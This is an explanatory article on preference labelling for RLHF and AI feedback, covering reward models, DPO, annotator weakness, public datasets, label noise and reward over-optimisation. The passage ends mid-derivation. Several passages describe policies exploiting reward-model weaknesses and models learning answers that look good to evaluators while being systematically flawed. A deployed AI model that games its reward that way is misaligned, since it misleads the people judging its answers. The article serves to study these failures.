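# Preference labels from annotators weaker than the model: AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and their limits

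## Preference labels and what it means for an annotator to be weaker than the model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT collect these labels after a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and use them to make the model more likely to give answers people like. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people give the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. An annotator is the person or model that gives the label.

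In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes preference training alongside two other methods used at the same stage of training chat models: imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference training covers the remaining tasks, where quality is hard to put into a rule. The annotator's opinion is the only standard for training on those tasks, so it matters a good deal whether she can judge the answers.

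### From one comparison to a trained model

Developers ask for comparisons because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, and follow one pair of answers through the whole process. The pair comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. A person asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

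A preference label contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. If the chosen answer has the right name but is also longer and more courteous than the rejected one, the label doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

The next step is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that puts out a single number, r. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It starts from the assumption that every item has some positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to the power r, and dividing top and bottom by A's strength, gives

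P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores counts. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a high score means "better than the alternatives" and never "good". Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

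Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer an invented score of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would push harder to put the Ramaphosa answer ahead. If the person had picked the Zuma answer, the same formula would have pushed that answer's score up, because it has no term for who the president is.

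The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the answers. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and τ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may drift away from the starting model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The annotator takes no part in this step. The reward model applies whatever pattern it found in her choices to answers she has never seen.

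Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), where β is a constant and π(answer) and π_ref(answer) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give the answer. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, and training depends on the annotators' labels in the same way.

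### Three ways of being weaker

People call an annotator "weaker than the model" in three situations, and the consequences for the label differ a great deal. She may be unable to write the answer herself, unable to tell which of two answers is better, or able to tell only with more time or better tools than she has on the job.

Suppose a mathematics student compares two proofs of a theorem that she could not have proved. She checks them line by line, finds that one divides by a quantity that might be zero, and correctly prefers the other. Her inability to write either proof doesn't matter, because the training uses only her preference label.

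An annotator can also be weaker than the model because she lacks time. If she has fifteen minutes to compare two programs of ten thousand lines each, she will skim them and guess, and her label may be no more accurate than a coin toss. With a day and a set of tests, she could run both and find the one that corrupts its data, so the developer can fix the label by paying for the day. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) notes that fully evaluating code takes a lot of effort as well as expertise. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the weakness of people who have AI build software for them as "situational rather than just competence-based", because they also lack the time and attention to say exactly what they want.

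The medical case is worse. Two answers about combining two medicines reach opposite conclusions, and both are fluent and offer a plausible mechanism. A lay annotator can't tell which is better however long she spends rereading them, because the deciding fact is in neither answer and nothing in them indicates what she is missing. She will still choose, based on what she can see, such as length, confidence and tone. The reward model is then trained on labels that look clean but record something other than medical quality. This is why an annotator's weakness invalidates the label outright only when she can't tell which answer is better. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, chose health advice as her leading example for much the same reason. GPT-3, the strongest public language model at the time, had been trained on a vast amount of material about symptoms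 and remedies, but there was no simple signal for getting it to give its best advice.

These cases overlap. If the lay annotator has a database of drug interactions, her difficulty becomes one of time and tools. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. If the program were that long, no practical amount of reading would be enough to judge it. The task matters too, since a professor of medicine is a weak annotator for tax law. "Weaker" therefore describes an annotator, a task and a budget together.

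### The gap between producing and checking

The student with the two proofs can manage because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this the generation-verification gap and distinguish at least three kinds. With facts, the gap is between recalling a name and recognising it, and with computations, it is between finding a solution and testing one. With matters of taste, people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it, though nobody has an objective measure of who is right.

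The gap between checking an answer and finding one is clearest in computation. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it, but finding one may take a very long search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained small models on pairs of valid and invalid routes. DPO-type models, whose own probabilities serve as the reward, learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid routes.

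The evidence from open-ended mathematics supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it first appears. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to frontier problems and then check their own steps, with human annotators as the reference. Each model checked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of correctly written steps, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting correct and incorrect candidates equally.

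In their own experiment, they taught invented facts to eight open models. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. After further training replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A labeller like this, asked about each name separately, could approve both Zuma and Ramaphosa. It is unclear whether a side-by-side comparison would bring out the difference.

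The gap in difficulty between producing and checking an answer can also close or reverse. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing a correct answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. A writer needs only one acceptable essay, whereas a checker has to judge whatever borderline essay arrives. The same paper shows that choosing between options is easier still than verifying one, since anyone who can verify each option can choose between them, but being able to choose doesn't mean being able to verify. A preference label therefore requires only the easiest kind of judgement, but it also records less, because the better of two wrong proofs is still labelled "chosen".

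Where no exact check exists, the checker can only judge quality approximately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that selecting answers with such a checker raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one. An easy check therefore makes up for the weakness of the annotator with the proofs but does little for the one with the medical answers.

### Accuracy, agreement and sandwiching

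High agreement between annotators does not show that their labels are accurate. For example, five lay readers may all choose the same wrong medical answer because it sounds more confident. Developers can measure agreement by sending the same pair to several people, but to measure accuracy they need gold labels, which they treat as correct. Gold labels are hardest to get on the tasks where annotators are weakest.

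Cotra proposed "sandwiching" as a way to get gold labels for an experiment. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model, using any technique except help from the experts, who then score the result. The experts stand in for knowledge that nobody will have once models surpass everyone, so Cotra agreed with a commenter that they must stay completely out of the training. The commenter was less hopeful than Cotra. He compared the task to getting a good contract out of a lawyer when you own a business but know no law, an old problem for which he saw no good solution in practice.

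Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. They used existing answer keys in place of the experts and let people talk to a chat model while answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions for which the participants lacked the knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for a story that takes fifteen to thirty minutes to read. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

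| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, votes pooled | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, QuALITY untimed) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The participants did better with the model than either did alone, as Bowman and colleagues wanted to show. The pooled votes better illustrate the difference between accuracy and agreement. Pooling added almost nine points on the exam questions but only 1.4 on the unread stories. One plausible explanation is that people know different things, so pooling partly cancels the gaps in their knowledge, whereas four people who have not read a story all lack the same information. With 100 questions per condition, this is only a hint. Confidence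 was also a poor guide to accuracy, since the assisted group's pooled vote was right on only 81% of the exam questions where it reached its maximum confidence of 99%.

Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody supervising a model beyond human ability will have that feedback. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task who did far better unaided than the others, because someone who outperforms the model cannot stand in for a non-expert.

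Zhou and colleagues applied the design to a more current task, in which a non-expert steers a model toward a requirements document for a website. Their method breaks the job into small multiple-choice decisions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the share of requirements met from 0.359 in free conversation to 0.554. In the main test, however, one model played the non-expert and another did the scoring, so the result depends on how well both models imitate people.

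### The argument that preference training has a ceiling

The worry about weak annotators comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. Preference training rewards what annotators prefer.
2. On a growing share of tasks, annotators cannot tell which answer is better.
3. Their errors on those tasks are systematic, and the trained model learns them.
4. An AI labeller, a model that gives the labels in place of people, does not remove those errors.

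Therefore preference training stops helping, or misleads, beyond the annotators' level.

The first premise follows almost directly from the loss, where the annotator's choice is the only information about quality. This limits the argument's reach, because training doesn't need an annotator's preference when a program can check the result. Cotra notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This did not harm its training, because the rules of Go determine who won.

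Burns and colleagues support the second premise with their example of a million lines of code, which is a thought experiment about future models rather than a count of today's tasks. Models produce answers that are harder to judge each year, but annotators also get better tools, so the share of tasks beyond annotators grows only if the difficulty of the answers increases faster than the tools improve.

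The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that annotators' errors are systematic and that the trained model learns them. If annotators erred at random, their errors would average out, and a high error rate would only mean that training needed more labels. Adding labels doesn't remove a systematic error, which recurs on recognisable kinds of answer. Saunders and colleagues feared that a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator and are "systematically flawed in a way that exploits human biases". Burns and colleagues likewise describe weak supervisors' errors as dependent on the particular example, which makes them much harder to correct than evenly spread noise. But their experiments are also the main evidence against the claim that the trained model learns the errors, since strong models trained on a weaker model's labels were more accurate than the weaker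 model.

The fourth premise holds only if enough of the human errors remain when an AI does the labelling, or if the AI's own errors do as much damage. Lambert reports that frontier models such as GPT-4 favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. He adds that a frontier model supplied the judgements in most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training, so these biases can already pass into other models. But an AI labeller need not make the same errors as people. One that has accurate information about drug interactions could label the medical pair correctly and still overrate long answers elsewhere.

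Preference training stops helping on a kind of answer once the labels for it are no better than chance. It misleads the model only if annotators pick the worse answer more often than the better one. Ignorance alone would not cause this, so something about the worse answer has to attract them.

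## Who supplies preference labels

Preference labels come from crowd workers, hired specialists, ordinary users and other language models. Many datasets mix these sources, and a developer who uses one relies on the judgement of everyone who labelled it. It helps to know who the annotators are because the ceiling argument depends on what they prefer and what they can tell apart. Much of the information about who labelled the public datasets is documented.

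### The main public datasets

Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022. Crowd workers talked with a model and chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) places HH-RLHF in a first generation of general-purpose datasets that suffered from weak models, simple prompts and loose quality control. To address these weaknesses, UltraFeedback (2023) used GPT-4 as the labeller. Nvidia kept human annotators for its HelpSteer series but trained and checked them more closely.

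The table covers five datasets, and most entries come from Wang and colleagues. The size of HH-RLHF comes from Tao and Li (2024), *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, and the size of HelpSteer2 comes from *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built SynPref-40M to train the series of reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and believed it was the largest curated collection at the time.

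| Dataset | Prompts from | Answers from | Labels from | Size | Licence or limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowd workers | Early chat models | Crowd workers | 124,500 pairs | MIT |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Existing prompt collections | Language models | GPT-4 | Scores, which developers turn into pairs | OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | ChatGPT users | Language models | Paid annotators | 10,679 pairs | CC-BY-4.0 |
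| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Chatbot users | 17 language models | Over 6,400 paid annotators | 40,476 pairs | CC-BY-4.0 |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | Over 40 public datasets | Mostly language models | The source datasets, then people and models | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | Depends on the source |

GPT-4 gave each answer in UltraFeedback its own score. According to Lambert, developers make a preference pair by matching the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. The resulting label doesn't record how far apart the scores were. If four answers scored 8, 7, 7 and 3, for example, the 8 could be paired with a 7 or with the 3, and the label would look the same. The smaller Orca DPO set has about 12,700 pairs. According to *Preference Packing* (2026), its makers constructed them with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

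Some labels come from people who did not intend to give them. Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums, where users wrote both the questions and the answers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that one comment is treated as better than another if it was posted later and still got a higher score. The timing matters because an older comment has had longer to gather votes. The forums range from cooking to legal advice, and a reader who votes for a legal answer may be unable to check it.

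Developers can also construct pairs in which they know the better answer in advance. Each pair in Code-Preference-Pairs contains a correct program and a copy with bugs inserted. Other developers pair answers from two weak models of unequal ability. Lambert gives the example of asking a model twice for a poem about a goldfish, once with the condition that every sentence start with the letter g. The poem written under that condition becomes the chosen answer to the request that includes it. He cites Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as evidence that such pairs improve instruction following and mathematics.

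Liu and colleagues list Tülu 3 among the projects that use strong language models as annotators, so its other preference data belongs in the same group as UltraFeedback. Ai2 also trained its later Olmo 3 models with DPO. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert says no open model has fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer sets as the largest recent releases of human preferences.

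*RightDiff* (2026) used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with public weights, to judge existing preference pairs. For each pair, Qwen listed the differences between the answers, wrote a rubric without seeing the answers, judged both answers on every criterion and gave a final preference. The researchers discarded a pair if Qwen's preference contradicted the existing label, which left about 109,000 pairs. This method cannot correct a wrong label, because a mislabelled pair is either dropped when Qwen disagrees with the label or kept, with a written justification, when Qwen makes the same mistake.

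### People and models in the same dataset

Liu and colleagues began with public pairs that already had labels, and annotators checked a small part of them by hand. Language models then labelled further pairs after seeing up to eight similar ones with human labels. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. For each pair the reward model got wrong, they added eight similar new pairs. For each pair it got right, they added 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p was the probability it gave to the correct label. A probability of 60% therefore led to four new pairs, and 95% led to one.

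Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, after which people did no more labelling. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs alone. They kept an existing label if it matched the judgment of this model and of either their best reward model or the language models.

Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs in the final set. Human annotation still mattered, because Liu and colleagues did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic curation, although they could not afford the strongest reasoning models at that scale. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement. With 290,000 curated pairs,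 however, a reward model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

### What a proprietary labeller costs

Lambert estimates that a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent, while one from a person costs a dollar or more. However, OpenAI's terms of use restrict training competing models on its models' outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that this can limit the commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), some of whom were then at the Toyota Research Institute, collected answers and labels from GPT-4 and Claude for *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They state in a footnote that the datasets are "for scientific evaluation only" and that the institute uses no data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally.

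To avoid the problem, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia built HelpSteer3 using answers only from models licensed for commercial use. For two models from the French developer Mistral, this required a contract. The conversations from ShareGPT, a collection volunteered by ChatGPT users, contained ChatGPT's replies. The team replaced these with new replies from its permitted models and showed annotators only the replacements.

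Human labels also have contractual limits. Lambert reports that data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data openly. Liu and colleagues checked that the licences of their source datasets allow redistribution, but GPT-4o and Claude also labelled part of the data, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms may apply too.

Proprietary labels are also hard to reproduce. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which tested 20 models, includes stored results and a warning that new queries may give different ones because providers change their models. Sharma and colleagues named the exact version of GPT-4 they used, but this helps others only while OpenAI keeps it running. Liu and colleagues used nearly twenty labellers during their project, some with web search, so repeating their work exactly would also require the same search results. Open weights remove most of this difficulty, since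 anyone who keeps a copy of the Qwen model behind *RightDiff* can run it again.

A popular labeller's biases, such as GPT-4's preference for answers like its own, also spread to the models trained on its labels. Wang and colleagues give GPT-4's accuracy as 86.0% on RewardBench, a test for reward models, and regard that accuracy as a limit on the quality of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. But GPT-4 also decided which answers count as correct for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts, so the test favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. A developer who trains on UltraFeedback and tests on those prompts may mistake agreement with GPT-4 for quality.

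Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or used very similar training data. An oddity in that model or data could appear in most of them, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that they were right.

Human labels don't provide a neutral standard either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer3. It did well on unseen pairs from that dataset, but its accuracy dropped substantially on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their annotators, so the drop doesn't reflect differences in annotators' taste alone.

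### From crowd workers to specialists

For the first HelpSteer dataset, Nvidia used about 200 annotators in the United States. Scale AI, a company that organises labelling work, had people review each annotation at least twice (*HelpSteer*, 2023). For HelpSteer3, Nvidia used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. A second company, Translated, supplied fluent speakers of 13 languages. About a quarter of the code annotators were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt.

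The choice of company may affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer "better", whereas Translated's more often called it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies train people differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

The HelpSteer3 paper does not report either company's pay rates. Scale AI adjusts pay to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and Translated ensures that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. Lambert estimates that buyers pay a dollar or more for a single human preference, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and about $500,000 for a small contract. At those prices, such a contract would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. It typically runs for six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the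 early batches. They have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead.

Liu and colleagues paid much less, between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. Their annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. In ten seconds, an annotator can notice that one answer is longer or more polite, but can hardly check a fact.

Wang and colleagues cite the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring specialists, despite having the strongest models, as evidence that specialists remain valuable. But these companies may be hiring them for work other than preference labelling. Lambert says that the other main uses of human data today are writing prompts and setting tasks at the limit of what models can do.

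Written instructions have become more detailed as annotators have become more qualified. *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses a scale from 0, for an answer that completely misses what the user wanted, to 4, for one that fully meets the request. The HelpSteer3 guidelines go into more detail. In one example, a model says that Spain has won the European football championship three times, in 1964, 2008 and 2012. Annotators must mark this as outdated and lower the correctness score, because Spain won again in July 2024. If the answer states the date up to which it holds, they still mark it as outdated but don't lower the score. Annotators must follow this rule even if they find such caveats annoying.

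Under the same guidelines, annotators skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and prompts that need an answer of more than 2,000 words. They would not label the pair of answers about combining two medicines, or two programs of ten thousand lines. Liu and colleagues also discarded a pair when an annotator could not decide which answer was better. These precautions are sensible for keeping the dataset clean, but they remove many of the cases where an annotator is most likely to be weaker than the model. High-quality labels on the remaining pairs are little evidence of how well annotators would judge the ones left out.

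Rubrics for individual prompts are more specific than general guidelines. A language model often writes them, and a model then scores answers against them during training. In one example that Lambert reprints, the model writing a rubric for a science question is given an ideal answer and must make every criterion clear to a non-expert without outside information. A grader who couldn't have solved a physics problem can then check whether an answer states that total mechanical energy stays the same. The expertise comes from whoever wrote the ideal answer, so a mistake in that answer would carry over into the rubric.

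### How often annotators agree

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.890 for HelpSteer3. This measure compares the disagreement between annotators with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The weighted version used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-step gap on the scale counts four times as much as a one-step gap. Wang and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as strong agreement.

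However, they calculated it after removing many of the disagreements. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team kept only the three judgements that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, the first three remain, their average rounds to −2, and the dataset records that the first answer is better. The label and the agreement rate both leave out the two annotators who preferred the second answer.

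*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports much lower agreement between annotators. Its κ for HelpSteer2 was 0.389, whereas Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered preference version. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, since the first figure covers about 12,000 pairs and the second 9,125. For MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair, κ was only 0.268. Published agreement rates therefore mean little unless readers know which judgements the researchers removed first.

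Researchers also differ in whose labels they treat as gold. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the sources of gold labels for a range of test sets, including majority votes, one person's opinion, upvote counts, answers that a program can verify, and joint work by people and models. Two reward models with the same accuracy on different tests may therefore have matched different standards.

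### Annotators who use language models

The HelpSteer3 annotators were allowed to search the web but not to use language models, and both companies took measures to enforce the ban. The rule is hard to enforce because a preference label is a single number, which looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. The required one or two sentences of justification give a reviewer only slightly more evidence. If many annotators broke the rule, the buyer would be paying human prices for AI feedback without knowing the labeller's identity.

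Liu and colleagues, by contrast, let annotators consult GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as long as a person made the final decision, and they still call the result human annotation. For pairs with an objective answer, a language model often judged correctness in advance, so annotators no longer had to consult one themselves. This makes the work much faster, but the person then starts from the model's judgement.

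The team later relabelled its human-verified pairs in several ways and compared the results with the original labels. People working without language models matched the original labels on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%. Language models guided by human labels matched 87% and 77%, which rose to 93% and 84% when they also saw similar pairs that people had labelled.

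These results support giving language models human examples, but they do not show that the best combination was 93% accurate. The original annotators had help from language models, and people without that help chose differently on 19% of the objective pairs. The models may have corrected human mistakes, or the original annotators may have accepted the models' mistakes. Checking the labels against an independent answer key could distinguish these explanations.

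Liu and colleagues found that language models were more efficient and reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code. For questions that only a specialist could judge, they considered models with search tools the only practical alternative to paying a specialist. The human annotators' weakness was therefore already a reason to use AI labellers in their project.

### What the frontier laboratories keep private

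The public datasets may be a poor guide to where the leading companies get their preference labels. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He says companies see human data as a major advantage over competitors, which gives them little reason to describe it. Researchers have shown that models trained with AI labels instead of human ones can still get good test scores, but they can't check whether the companies with the most data have reached the same conclusion.

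The instructions to annotators are mostly private too. OpenAI released those for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, and now publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Outsiders do not know how this document translates into annotators' instructions. If a model departs from the Model Spec, they cannot tell whether the instructions differed from it, the annotators ignored the instructions, or training failed to pass on the annotators' preferences.

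Users also supply an unknown share of the labels. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and Lambert reproduces an example in which the two are nearly identical. Some companies train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. These users have no training as annotators and no guidelines, and they often can't check the answers because they were asking about something they didn't know.

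## How labelling errors reach the trained model

Crowd workers, specialists, users and language models all mislabel some pairs. The damage to the trained model depends more on which pairs they mislabel than on how many, because random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, average out over many labels, but systematic errors don't.

### What random flips do

Suppose annotators who made no slips would prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and every label then has the same chance ε of flipping. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label did not flip, or she preferred B and it did. Adding the two probabilities gives

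P' = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P,

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

P' − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the better answer still gets most of the labels. At exactly one half, every pair looks like a tie, and above one half, the worse answer gets most of the labels.

Flips also shrink the differences between rewards. With enough labels, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the difference between two scores towards log(P' / (1 − P')). *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same result for DPO. In the earlier example, the Ramaphosa answer scored 1 point more than the Zuma answer, so P was 73%. If 35% of labels flip, P' is 57% and the difference falls to 0.28. A difference of 5 falls to 0.61, and no difference can exceed 0.62. The better answer still scores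 higher, but the scores barely separate a slightly better answer from a far better one.

Random label flips shrink the differences in reward between responses. Halving every difference has the same effect on the policy as doubling τ, the strength of the KL penalty, so the policy stays closer to its starting point unless the developer weakens the penalty to compensate.

Flips also raise the number of labels a developer needs. When the true preference is weak, the share of n labels that favour A varies by about 1/(2√n) from one sample to the next. To see which answer is preferred, the developer needs this variation to be smaller than the distance between P' and one half, which flips multiply by 1 − 2ε. The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 11 times at 35% and 100 times at 45%.

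The increase in labels needed is even larger for strong preferences. If everyone would choose A, one clean label is enough, but if 35% of labels are flipped, it takes nearly thirty for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Developers seldom collect that many for one pair, so they rely on the reward model to pool what it learns from similar pairs.

### Two annotators with the same accuracy

Annotator A mislabels a random 35% of pairs. Annotator B labels 80% of the easy pairs correctly but only 30% of the hard ones, because confident wrong answers appeal to him. Easy pairs make up 70% of the data, so his overall accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%, the same as A's.

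The table shows how often the majority of labels favours the better answer, assuming each annotator labels many similar pairs and errors are independent within each kind of pair.

| Labels pooled | A, any pair | B, easy pairs | B, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 80% | 30% |
| 11 | 85% | 99% | 8% |
| 101 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With enough labels, A's reward model ranks every kind of pair correctly. B's reward model ranks the easy pairs correctly but the hard ones backwards, scoring the confident wrong answer higher than the correct one by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. More labels from B only make the estimate of this gap more precise.

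A developer without gold labels would normally test each reward model on fresh labels from the annotator whose labels trained it, and the worse model would score higher. Against gold labels, A's reward model would be right on 100% of pairs and B's on 70%. But A's reward model would match only 65% of A's fresh labels, because random slips are unpredictable. B's would match 80% of B's fresh labels on easy pairs and 70% on hard ones, or 77% overall.

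The example assumes that the reward model can distinguish hard pairs from easy ones and reproduces B's habits on each. A capable model might instead apply what it learned from the easy pairs to the hard ones. Burns and colleagues found that strong students don't copy all of their weak supervisors' errors.

### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

A reward model that overrates a few answers can still ruin a policy, because optimisation makes those answers more common. The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a policy answers a hard medical question correctly 95% of the time and gives a confident wrong answer 5% of the time. If the reward model scores the wrong answer above the correct one, best-of-n returns a wrong answer whenever any of the n answers is wrong. This happens 5%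 of the time when n is 1, 56% when n is 16 and 96% when n is 64. If the reward model scores the correct answer higher, best-of-n returns a wrong answer only when all n answers are wrong.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Further training can raise the reward model's score while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called reward over-optimisation.

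Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with GPT-3 models at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favour of the answer with the higher score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy.

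As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

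Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Leo Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

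The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes by the gold reward model's standard. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without annotator error, simply because the proxy has learned from a limited number of pairs. Annotators' own errors add to the problem, but the experiment leaves them out, as Leo Gao and colleagues acknowledge when they mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If the gold reward model had favoured confident answers, like B, its score would have gone up as the policy's medical answers got worse.

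Their analysis also helps to explain why random and systematic errors differ so much under optimisation. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If an answer scores x points above the average, its expected quality is above the average by

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

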